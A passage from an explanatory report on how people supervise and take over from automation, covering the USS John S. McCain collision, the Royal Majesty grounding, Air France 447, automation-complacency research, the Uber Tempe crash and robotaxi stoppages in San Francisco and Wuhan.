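The helm and aft steering each had a large red override button that took steering away from every other station. The NTSB concluded that pressing the button on the bridge when the trouble began would have restored steering and probably prevented the collision, according to findings reprinted in the boating magazine PassageMaker.

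Pressing the "emergency-override-to-manual" button was the first step in the ship's emergency procedure. The helmsman did not press it, because he thought it would send control to aft steering, a belief many of the crew shared. The officer in charge of the watch, who believed the ship was already in backup manual mode, also told him to skip the step.

The two-person safeguard was missing when the McCain's helmsman lost steering. According to the Navy's timeline, the lee helm had taken steering in computer-assisted mode, so the safeguard was probably back in force when the helmsman needed steering returned. The override would have worked either way, without anyone having to work out what had gone wrong.

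An override can help with real faults too. In August 2023 the crew of the cargo ship BBC Africa transferred steering from one side of the bridge to the centre, and the rudder swung hard left against the helmsman's commands. The chief officer pressed the ordinary transfer button several times without success. The crew had about a third as long to respond as the McCain's crew. The captain regained control with the emergency override after about a minute, too late to avoid a moored ship, Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

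### What the Navy and the NTSB blamed

The Navy and the NTSB agree on most of the facts. In its October 2017 report, the Navy listed three causes: the crew lost track of the situation after making mistakes with the controls, broke the rules for avoiding collisions, and did not know the steering and propulsion systems well enough. The Navy called a captain's responsibility for a ship "absolute" but said no one person was fully to blame. It described how any station could take control of the steering in backup manual mode, but did so under the heading "Training".

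The NTSB found that the probable cause of the McCain collision was the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures on the bridge. It listed the crew's confusion, their failure to follow the emergency procedure and the use of the backup manual steering mode as contributing factors.

The training evidence fits both accounts, but it supports the NTSB's emphasis. The chief petty officer who trained the helmsmen had received at most an hour of instruction. Sailors could qualify without showing that they could transfer control between stations, and the written procedures on the bridge did not explain how. The lee helmsman and the supervisor had come from a cruiser with different controls. The 14 people on the bridge had averaged about five hours' rest in the previous 24. A better captain could have corrected some of these problems, and the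 McCain's captain had rejected advice to bring in extra, specially qualified crew for the strait. But he depended on the Navy for much of the training and documentation.

The consoles' share of the blame is less clear. The NTSB found that the touch-screen design made the crew's errors more likely, but did not include the design in its probable cause. In a wider review of recent accidents, the Navy had already acknowledged "known vulnerabilities" in how the system transferred steering and thrust. Navy investigators also found that nobody had clearly explained these vulnerabilities to crews.

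Other crews have made similar mistakes. The Naval Safety Command describes four incidents in which steering seemed to fail or the ship went off course, but the steering hardware did not fail in any of them. On one ship, aft steering still had control after checks the previous day. When the bridge reported a loss of steering, the sailor in aft steering tried to take control and instead handed it back. On another ship, a mariner mistook a ringing phone for the steering alarm and took control without telling the bridge. These cases suggest that confusion over who is steering is a common hazard, though they do not show that touch screens cause it. The fleet has more than 20 types of console, and the summary does not identify which types were involved.

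The Navy prosecuted the captain and the chief petty officer. It dropped a homicide charge against the captain, and both men pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. By then the Navy had instructed every destroyer with the system to have one sailor steer and another control the speed, as the captain had ordered that night. The NTSB objected to his timing, because he had changed the arrangement while close to other ships.

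### Physical throttles return

In surveys after the collision, Navy crews overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who oversaw the Navy's ship programmes, called the touch-screen controls "overly complex" and said the crews' main request was "just give us the throttles that we can use", according to USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019). A pair of levers lets a sailor see and feel whether the two propellers have the same setting. A report quoted by the military news site Task & Purpose made a similar point about "immediate and tactile feedback".

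The Navy scheduled the first installation for summer 2020. Miller and colleagues reported that it planned to refit 32 existing destroyers over seven years and put the new controls on newly built ones. That schedule would run to about the end of 2026. Physical throttles address the mismatched propellers, but they do not prevent steering control from moving to another station, so the Navy also planned simpler screens.

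The NTSB made seven recommendations in 2019. Besides better console design, it asked the Navy to:

- keep destroyers in computer-assisted modes except in an emergency;
- write procedures for moving steering and thrust between all bridge stations;
- explain in its manuals how to link and unlink the throttles;
- require helmsmen and their supervisors to demonstrate these skills;
- give crews guidance on using the radio;
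- adopt the rest standards that apply to merchant sailors.

The Navy had already made some progress on training by requiring captains, from autumn 2018, to certify that their crews could transfer control between stations. It later introduced a fatigue programme that schedules watches around the body's daily rhythm and protects time for sleep, according to the Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*. The programme addresses the same problem as the NTSB's recommendation on rest but uses a different standard. Public accounts do not make clear whether the Navy now keeps its destroyers out of backup manual mode, or how many of them have the new throttles.

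### The Royal Majesty's missing position

The Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at midday on 9 June 1995, carrying 1,509 people. The weather was good and the ship's officers were experienced. At 22:25 the following evening, the ship ran onto a shoal east of Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles west of where the officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the grounding cost the owners about $7 million in damage and lost revenue.

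The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traced the error to a loose antenna cable. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable had separated enough that the GPS receiver lost the satellites. The receiver recovered briefly, but by 13:12 it had lost them for the rest of the voyage. The cable ran exposed across the roof of the bridge, where someone could have tripped over it, but investigators could not determine what had pulled it loose.

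The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, using the compass and speed log to add the distance travelled in each direction. If a ship heads due north at 14 knots for ten hours, dead reckoning puts it 140 nautical miles north of where it started, even if a half-knot current has also carried it five miles west. Wind and current pushed the Royal Majesty west in much this way, but its estimated position stayed on the planned route, so the autopilot made no correction.

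The receiver gave a one-second series of chirps, then displayed "DR" for dead reckoning and "SOL" to show that it had no satellite solution. It was in the chart room behind the main console, where the officer on watch could easily miss the chirps and the display. The receiver had a connection for a louder external alarm, but the installer had not used it.

The autopilot could have detected the fault, because the GPS receiver marked its data as invalid. But STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had expected a GPS receiver without a satellite signal to send blank positions or stop sending. It had not programmed the autopilot to check the marker that Raytheon's receiver used instead. The industry's data standard had no code that this kind of receiver could use to report that it was using dead reckoning. The NTSB still thought that STN Atlas should have programmed the autopilot to check the marker.

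### Checks that repeated the error

The officers relied mainly on an alarm that sounded if the GPS position and the autopilot's own estimate differed by more than 200 metres. This had worked before because, when the GPS signal was poor, the positions usually jumped about and set off the alarm.

With the antenna disconnected, the alarm could not detect the ship's drift because the receiver and the autopilot were both using dead reckoning with the same compass and speed readings. Both positions were wrong by the same amount, so the difference between them stayed at zero however far the ship drifted. As in Ohio, the lack of an alarm reassured the officers.

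They also plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart was not an independent check. The receiver's small screen also displayed "DR" and "SOL". They all knew what the letters meant but testified that they had not noticed them. The map on the radar screen used the same positions, so it agreed with the chart when the captain compared the two on frequent visits to the bridge.

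The ship had an independent source of position data in Loran-C, a navigation system based on radio stations on land. Loran-C gave the correct position when the ship grounded, and the NTSB found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier. The chief officer testified that he had compared Loran-C with the GPS at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found them about a mile apart. Such a small difference is hard to reconcile with more than a day of drifting off course, and the NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately comparing the two systems. The second officer, on watch when the ship grounded, considered Loran-C a backup to use only if the GPS failed, so he had to know of a failure before he would turn to it.

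Both systems were already sending their positions to the autopilot, which used only the one the crew selected. Near Bermuda, officers expected the two systems to agree within a mile, so an alarm that compared them could have allowed a difference of two miles without constantly sounding. The error in the ship's position grew by about half a nautical mile an hour on average. If it grew steadily, the alarm would have gone off after about four hours, more than a day before the grounding.

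### The last evening

As the ship approached land, its officers had several chances to check the display against the sea around them:

| Time on 10 June | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 18:45 | A radar target appeared where the chief officer expected the first buoy of the Boston shipping lanes | He accepted it without seeing the buoy itself; it was probably a different one, 15 miles away |
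| About 20:30 | Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights | The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing |
| 20:42 | A fishing boat radioed a cruise ship near the Royal Majesty's true position | Nobody is known to have recognised the warning |
| 21:45 | The captain asked about the second buoy | The second officer said he had seen it, though he had not |
| Soon after 22:10 | A lookout reported blue and white water ahead | The second officer again did nothing |
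| 22:20 | The ship swerved unexpectedly | He switched to manual steering |

The first mistake was partly bad luck, because the wrong buoy appeared at almost exactly the right time, and glare from the setting sun made it hard to identify. The NTSB also thought it reasonable to ignore the fishing boat's call, which was not urgent and gave a position far from where the second officer believed he was.

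The later evidence was harder to dismiss, because the red lights came from radio towers on Nantucket, about 30 miles from the shipping lanes and normally out of sight from them. The second officer had told the captain that he had seen the buoy. He explained that he said this because he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and thought the radar might have missed the buoy. He was using the faulty display to reject evidence that it was wrong, much as FirstEnergy's operators had checked callers' warnings against an alarm program that had stopped working. His answer also misled the captain, who had asked about the buoys so that he could check the ship's position without relying on the GPS.

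Other instruments could still have warned the crew in time. The radar would have shown Nantucket at its 12-mile range, but the second officer had reduced the range to six miles. The depth alarm normally sounded when there was less than three metres of water under the keel, but someone had set it to zero, as the crew did in port to stop it sounding constantly, and nobody had changed it back. The NTSB estimated that the normal setting might have given as much as 40 minutes' warning.

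The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, along with the cruise line's poor training, faults in the system's design and the second officer's failure to act. It described the officers as "out of the control loop", the problem Bainbridge had warned about, and suggested that they saw no need to check their position against a second source because the GPS had worked well for more than three years. STN Atlas had warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in supervising a system that never failed.

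### Control that moved and a position that was gone

The McCain's crew thought they had lost steering, but control had only moved to another console. They had lost view of their own controls, so they could not use the steering that was still available. The Royal Majesty's officers also suffered a loss of view, because they did not know that their position fix was gone. They could still steer, and the second officer switched to manual steering five minutes before the grounding.

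Both ships displayed the correct information in small text, as a station name on the McCain and a few letters on the Royal Majesty. The two crews needed different help. More backup equipment would have helped the McCain little, since it already had spare steering units and five places to steer from. Its crew needed to see clearly which station was in control and to know what the red button did. In the Royal Majesty case, the NTSB wanted autopilots to compare independent position receivers, and alarms to keep sounding until someone responded. Such comparisons matter more on an uncrewed vessel, which has no lookout on board to report an unexpected light.

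The McCain's crew also had far less time, about three minutes, and used it to fix the wrong problem. The Royal Majesty's officers had about 33 hours. At almost any point after the first few hours, they could have found the position error by checking the Loran-C receiver for a few minutes, but nothing had prompted them to look.

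## Air France 447 and experiments on taking over from automation

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, lost its airspeed readings over the Atlantic. The autopilot switched off, and an alarm alerted the two co-pilots in the cockpit that they had to fly by hand. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds later, killing all 228 people on board.

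Unlike the changes that misled the crews of the McCain and the Royal Majesty, the handover on flight 447 was loud and immediate, and a pilot took the controls within seconds. But the pilots never understood what the aircraft was doing. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, reconstructs the flight from recorders that search teams recovered from the seabed 23 months after the crash.

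### Why the autopilot handed over

An airliner measures its speed with Pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes that catch the oncoming air. Computers calculate the speed from the difference between the pressure inside the tube and the pressure of the surrounding air. The A330 has three probes, each with its own computer and an electric heater. High storm clouds sometimes contain more ice crystals than the heater can melt. The crystals then collect inside the tube and the indicated speed drops, usually for a minute or two. In the BEA's worked example, an A330 flying at 272 knots would show 97 knots, with an altitude reading about 300 feet too low.

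Three probes protect against the failure of one. The flight control computers normally use the middle reading and reject any that differs too much from the others. On flight 447, ice probably blocked several probes within seconds, which left the computers without a reliable majority. The Royal Majesty's position alarm had a similar weakness, because the two positions it compared could go wrong together.

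The autopilot needs at least two valid sets of air data, so it disconnected at 02:10:05 UTC. The automatic control of engine power also disconnected, and the flight control computers, which turn the pilots' stick movements into movements of the wing and tail surfaces, switched to a reduced mode called "alternate law".

This second change mattered because of the danger of a stall. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when the angle at which it meets the air (the angle of attack) is too steep. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. In the A330's normal mode, the computers prevent a stall even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back, but in alternate law the pilots get only a warning.

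The autopilot disconnected by design, because automation that followed false speed readings could steer the aircraft into danger. Pilots can manage for a while without knowing their speed, because the aircraft will stay within a safe range if they hold a suitable nose angle and engine power. Airbus and the regulators expected a crew to steady the aircraft, recognise the failure and then apply the written procedure for unreliable airspeed.

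### Forty-six seconds to the stall warning

The captain had left for a rest about eight minutes earlier. The co-pilot flying from the right seat had 807 hours on this type of aircraft, and the colleague monitoring him from the left seat had 4,479. At that height and speed, the normal angle of attack was only about 1.5 degrees below the level that triggers the stall warning.

| Time (UTC) | Aircraft | Crew |
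|---|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | Autopilot disconnects; aircraft rolls right | Flying pilot takes control and raises the nose |
| 02:10:10 | Stall warning sounds briefly | Monitoring pilot asks what it is |
| 02:10:16 | Speed readings are wrong | Monitoring pilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 02:10:36 | Left speed display recovers, at 223 knots | Flying pilot has lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb |
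| 02:10:51 | Stall warning begins to sound continuously | Flying pilot selects full power and raises the nose again |
| About 02:11:42 | Aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute; warning stops | Captain returns |
| 02:14:28 | Aircraft hits the sea | |

The aircraft rolled 8.4 degrees in the first two seconds. The pilot at the controls corrected with large sideways movements of the stick, but the roll controls responded differently in alternate law, which made it harder to steady the wings. He also pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The BEA thought the first pull was understandable, because he was startled and his display may have shown a false altitude loss of about 300 feet, but it could not establish why he kept pulling.

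The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, losing speed as it gained height. By a rough calculation, a 3,000-foot climb would reduce the aircraft's speed at the time by about 17% if the engines added no energy. The engines were also producing less power than level flight needed, because the crew had just slowed down for turbulence and the power setting had frozen when its automatic control disconnected. The flying pilot restored the power at 02:10:23, but by then the aircraft was climbing steeply.

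The monitoring pilot noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend. The BEA judged these instructions imprecise but good enough to keep the aircraft safe for the moment. The flying pilot agreed and lowered the nose, but not far enough to stop the climb. The monitoring pilot went back to diagnosing the fault and then turned to calling the captain.

The original fault was brief. The left display showed the wrong speed for 29 seconds, the standby instrument for 54 and the right display for at most 61. About 15 seconds after the continuous stall warning began, all three displays agreed on 185 knots. The pilots again had correct speed readings, and the engines were working, but the aircraft was stalling.

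### A warning that stopped as the stall deepened

The stall warning sounded for 54 seconds without a break. Neither pilot mentioned it. The BEA considered several explanations and could not settle on one:

- The pilots may not have registered it. Another alert, the "C-chord", had sounded for 34 of the previous 46 seconds.
- They may have thought it false. They had heard brief stall warnings after the disconnection, and the flying pilot may still have believed that the aircraft could not stall.
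- The flying pilot may have feared flying too fast. Some of the pilots' training material linked shaking of the aircraft with excessive speed as well as with a stall, although on the A330 it occurs only near a stall.
- He may have followed the flight director, a pair of guidance bars on the main display. The bars had disappeared when the speeds failed and then returned without any action by the crew, in a mode that called for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute.

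Then the warning stopped, though the aircraft was still stalled. The sensors that measure the angle of attack need enough airflow to work properly, so to prevent false alarms, the designers had programmed the computers to disregard them when every measured speed was below 60 knots. In the stall, the angle of attack exceeded 40 degrees and the measured speeds were so low that the computers disregarded accurate evidence of the stall.

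When the flying pilot lowered the nose, the measurements became valid again and the stall warning sounded. At least twice he responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped. A pilot relying on it would have concluded that lowering the nose, the correct action, was dangerous. The warning system was following its specification, unlike the alarm system in Ohio, which went silent because of a software fault.

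The on-and-off alarm also made it harder for the captain to work out what had happened. But it cannot explain why the crew failed to act during the first 54 seconds, and the BEA thought it was probably too late to recover by the time the captain returned.

### What the pilots lacked

The pilots had no clear statement of the fault. The computers had detected that the speeds were inconsistent, but the message screen listed only the consequences, such as the disconnected autopilot and the change to alternate law. One message gave a maximum speed without a minimum, which may have encouraged the fear of flying too fast. The cockpit also had no angle-of-attack display.

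The co-pilots also lacked practice. Both had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed a few months earlier, but neither had trained for it at high altitude or practised flying by hand there. Their stall training was at about 10,000 feet, and they expected the warning and had prepared their response. This closely fits Bainbridge's argument that automation removes the practice people need to take over.

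It was also unclear who was in charge. The captain had implied, without saying so in front of both men, that the less experienced co-pilot would be his deputy. In the emergency the more experienced co-pilot began to lead, but nobody formally transferred command. The A330's small side-sticks made it hard for either pilot to see what the other was doing. At 02:11:37 the monitoring pilot took control, and his colleague took it back almost immediately without saying so. Later both moved their sticks at the same time.

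Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the monitoring pilot correctly said that the speeds were gone, but neither pilot called for the procedure. Crews in earlier incidents had also failed to use it. The BEA found that none of the crews who lost their speed readings in cruise had applied the emergency manoeuvre, and almost all who heard a stall warning had considered it irrelevant. Those crews had stayed close to their intended flight paths. Their safe outcomes reassured Airbus, Air France and the regulators that the procedure controlled the risk, although crews were not using it in practice.

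### New probes and new training

Air France began replacing the Pitot probes on its aircraft on 30 May 2009, two days before the accident, and finished by 11 June. The European regulator, EASA, had earlier studied cases of icing and decided not to make the change compulsory. After the accident, it banned the older model and allowed no more than one of the newer probes from the same manufacturer on each aircraft. Air France then fitted another manufacturer's probes, at first in two positions and by February 2010 in all three. Better probes are less likely to be blocked, but if all three are identical, the same conditions can still make them fail together.

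From summer 2009, Air France's pilots had an extra simulator session on unreliable airspeed, high-altitude flight in alternate law and the approach to a stall. In March 2010, the airline changed its rules so that the captain names the relief pilot, who sits on the left and monitors while the other co-pilot flies. Airbus recommended similar high-altitude practice to other airlines.

The BEA also asked regulators to consider a display of the angle of attack and a dedicated warning when the computers detect unreliable speeds. It wanted them to review the stall warning's 60-knot cut-off and the automatic return of the guidance bars. Its request for training that includes surprise was the hardest to meet. Crews normally know which failures a simulator session will contain, so they practise the procedure without the shock that made it difficult to use on flight 447.

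### The conviction of Airbus and Air France

A French court cleared Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter in April 2023. It found errors of "imprudence" but "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal reversed that decision and convicted both companies. It held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*, and fined each the maximum €225,000. Airbus said it would appeal, according to Al Jazeera's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) reported that the 17-year legal battle was expected to continue.

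The word "solely" goes further than the BEA's report, which includes the pilots' actions in the chain of events and attributes them partly to training, cockpit design and the handling of earlier incidents. But the BEA does not assign legal blame, so a court could accept its whole account and still hold the companies responsible for the conditions in which the pilots failed.

### Missed failures in the laboratory

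Psychologists were studying how people supervise automation years before the accident. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they called the first empirical evidence of how "complacency" affects performance. In their main experiment, 24 non-pilots completed four half-hour sessions of a simple flight simulation. By hand, they kept a moving marker on target and balanced fuel between tanks. An automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected abnormal readings, and participants had to step in whenever it missed one.

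The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between good and poor every ten minutes for others. People with the constant version caught about 33% of the failures it missed, compared with about 82% for those with the changing version. When monitoring the gauges was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently with either version. So participants were able to spot the failures, but when they were busy they paid less attention to an automated task that seemed not to need it.

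This was a short experiment with novices, so the percentages should not be applied to a cockpit, but the pattern seems to be more general. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. It also concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's advice when it is wrong or to miss a problem because the computer did not flag it. The flying pilot on flight 447 may have shown this bias if he followed the guidance bars into the stall.

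Complacency describes the crew of the Royal Majesty better than the pilots of flight 447, who knew at once that the autopilot had disconnected. The pilots' difficulty was closer to the one that Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Participants made route decisions for a simulated car journey at one of five levels of automation, from none to full, until the computer failed and they had to decide alone. Those who had relied on full automation then took longer to decide than those who had worked by hand, and they understood the situation less well. Participants who had kept some part in the decisions were less affected. Endsley and Kiris attributed the effect to the shift from active work to passive watching.

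### Does more automation make failures worse?

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. They found that more automation improved routine performance and, less clearly, reduced workload. It also reduced people's awareness of the situation and worsened their performance when the automation failed. The harm was most likely when the automation went from helping people interpret information to choosing actions for them. Wickens and others call this the "lumberjack effect" because taller trees fall harder.

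Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) disputed that the lumberjack effect carries over to real work. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, they tested licensed nuclear operators in a realistic control-room simulator and did not find the expected trade-off. They had good reason to doubt the earlier evidence, much of which came from students doing simplified tasks after brief training. Professional operators know their plant, work in teams and have many other ways to follow what is happening. A designer who accepts the effect may withhold useful automation to prevent a problem that such operators would not have.

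Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in the same journal that the study was not a proper test. They objected to the kind of automation it used and how it measured awareness, and pointed out that it did not measure routine performance. They argued that the operators' own ratings gave the lumberjack effect some support. They also suspected that the study had too few participants to detect a moderate effect.

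The reply weakens the claim that control rooms are free of the trade-off, but it does not show that the trade-off exists there. A small study that finds no effect is only weak evidence that there is none, and laboratory results, however many, cannot establish how large the effect is among trained crews. Flight 447 shows that professionals can fail badly after a handover, but one accident cannot show whether less automation would have made such failures rarer.

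### How quickly drivers take over

Research on cars has focused on how quickly drivers respond. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Drivers took over in about 2.7 seconds on average, but the averages for different experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. People responded faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and when the alert used sound or vibration. They responded more slowly when they were holding a device or doing another visual task.

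Most of these studies used simulators, and the participants knew that researchers were watching them. A fast response is also not necessarily a good one. The pilot on flight 447 announced that he had the controls almost as soon as the autopilot disconnected, but his first movements of the stick helped to destabilise the aircraft. Car designers need to know how long drivers take to understand the situation and act correctly, which may be much longer than the time they take to grab the wheel.

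### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes with one safety driver at the wheel. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) used the car's own data to show what happened next:

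| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
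| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The car tracked her continuously, but each time the software changed its classification of her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Its predictions therefore repeatedly left out her steady movement across the road. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it predicted that anything it classified as a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane.

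With 1.2 seconds left, the system registered an emergency and, by design, did nothing for one second. Uber called this "action suppression". Its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, so the pause gave the system time to check the hazard and the driver time to take over. The system did not alert the driver when the pause began.

Even after the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gradually. In this crash, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, less than a tenth of the average takeover time in Zhang's analysis. The driver began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at about 63 km/h, and braked after the impact.

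Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's speeds, immediate braking at that limit with 1.2 seconds left would have cut the impact speed to about 28 km/h. But Uber had also limited how sharply the braking could build up, and under that limit the car would still have hit her at about 56 km/h. Removing the one-second pause would have achieved little unless Uber had also relaxed the limit on build-up. An alert at the start of the pause would have come too late for most drivers.

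There were better opportunities to prevent the crash earlier. The driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up about one second before it, while the car travelled roughly 100 metres. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

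The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. It blamed Uber for failing to plan for such a familiar problem. Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking were designed to switch off while Uber's system was driving, and Uber had not fully replaced them. Uber had a camera facing the driver, but rarely checked the recordings to see whether its drivers were paying attention.

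The company had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune. The remaining operator had to watch the road, supervise the software, report unusual events on a tablet and be ready to take over at any moment. The software's designers had limited emergency braking because they assumed the operator would step in.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking cannot prevent a collision. Uber also made Volvo's safety systems available during automated driving, put a second person back in each test car and began monitoring drivers' attention in real time. Later driverless fleets removed the person at the wheel and relied on remote staff.

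## Robotaxi fleets that stopped in San Francisco and Wuhan

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Driverless taxis from Waymo stopped at intersections and waited for advice from remote staff, who had more requests than they could answer promptly. On 31 March 2026 at least 100 taxis run by the Chinese internet company Baidu stopped in Wuhan, some on elevated roads with traffic passing on both sides.

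Unlike Uber's test car in Tempe, these cars had nobody at the wheel, so once stopped they depended on their own software or on remote staff. Stopping is a cautious response for one car on a quiet street, but a hundred cars stopping on the same evening can block ambulances, other drivers and each other.

### How a car asks for help

Onboard software drives the car. If it needs help choosing how to proceed, it sends a question to a remote assistance agent and can use or reject the answer. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), agents do not watch the cars continuously. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars.

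In Sheridan's supervisory control, the person decides when to step in. Waymo's agents receive a request only when a car's software detects that it needs help, so they receive none when the software misreads a situation with high confidence.

Waymo (2026) told its state regulator in a filing that a car requesting help with an intersection does not move until an agent has handled the request. The software keeps control of the car while it waits, so the agent takes part in that one decision but does not drive.

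Under California's rules, a remote assistant gives the car information, advice or a new goal, while a remote driver does some or all of the driving in real time, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Tesla allows its remote staff to drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. At Waymo, only the US-based Event Response Team, which handles crashes and safety incidents, can remotely move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

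The safety engineer Philip Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the industry uses this distinction to avoid accountability. He says that all robotaxis have remote drivers and that what matters is whether the car and its remote staff are acceptably safe together.

A school bus incident supports his second point. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites an NTSB finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a bus whose stop sign was out, after relying on incorrect information from an agent. All seven companies the office questioned had given assurances that their software would ignore dangerous advice. None would disclose how often its staff help the cars.

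### A stop that may not be safe

A driverless car that cannot continue its trip should reach a minimal risk condition, which California's older rules called a "low-risk operating condition". The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for driverless cars. A January 2026 draft of its new rules, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), describes a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The draft definition does not specify where the car should stop, and a car can be stable and stopped in the middle of an intersection as well as on the hard shoulder.

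In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith presses for a minimum standard in the industry's own definition, which is part of SAE J3016, a document that also ranks automation by level. A level 4 car can reach a minimal risk condition by itself, while a level 3 car may rely on a person to take over. Smith argues that a car is arguably level 3 if it simply pauses in an active lane to await remote assistance, in a way a human driver would not. That classification would fit poorly with a robotaxi, which has no one in the driver's seat to take over.

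### San Francisco on 20 December

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. It sometimes also requests an agent's confirmation that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the blackout, described this confirmation as a precaution that dated from the company's early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on 20 December, but the company has not said how many of those crossings needed an agent's confirmation.

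| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Some signals are already dark; Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 17:46 | The mayor tells Waymo's chief executive that a car is blocking a fire engine |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service and hurries to park or recall the fleet |
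| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

Most of these times come from Waymo's filing. The mayor's text message comes from Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), which also reports that he kept sending the locations of stuck cars for another three hours.

The arrangement worked for five hours. Waymo staff told a city hearing in March that as the blackout continued into the evening, cars met more dark intersections and sent more requests than the agents could handle at the usual speed. According to The Voice of San Francisco, they said the company had not stopped sooner because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations, so it did not cancel trips in progress, and because the power company's estimates for restoring service had been too optimistic.

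### How many cars stopped, and for how long

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo stayed "tight-lipped" when officials questioned it at a conference on 9 January. The company said the number of stoppages was a trade secret, and the judge reprimanded it for this. Waymo voluntarily published the number three weeks later.

Between 12:00 and 23:00, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the blackout area. They made 1,593 stops that met the state's definition of a stoppage, which is a stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's summary of the March hearing, mistakenly reports this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. There were only 829 cars, and some stopped more than once.

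In more than 96% of the stops, the car resumed driving by itself. The authority counted at least 63 times when staff or first responders had to retrieve cars by hand, which matches the remaining 4%.

The 1,593 stops each lasted at least two minutes, so the cars were stationary for at least 53 hours in total. Waymo cautions that the count includes stops with other causes, such as congestion and other drivers' erratic behaviour, so it does not measure the fleet's effect on traffic. It would be more useful to know how long each car obstructed traffic. The regulator had asked for waiting times, but the filing includes none, and at the March hearing Waymo declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many agents it had for each car.

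### What the city and outside engineers saw

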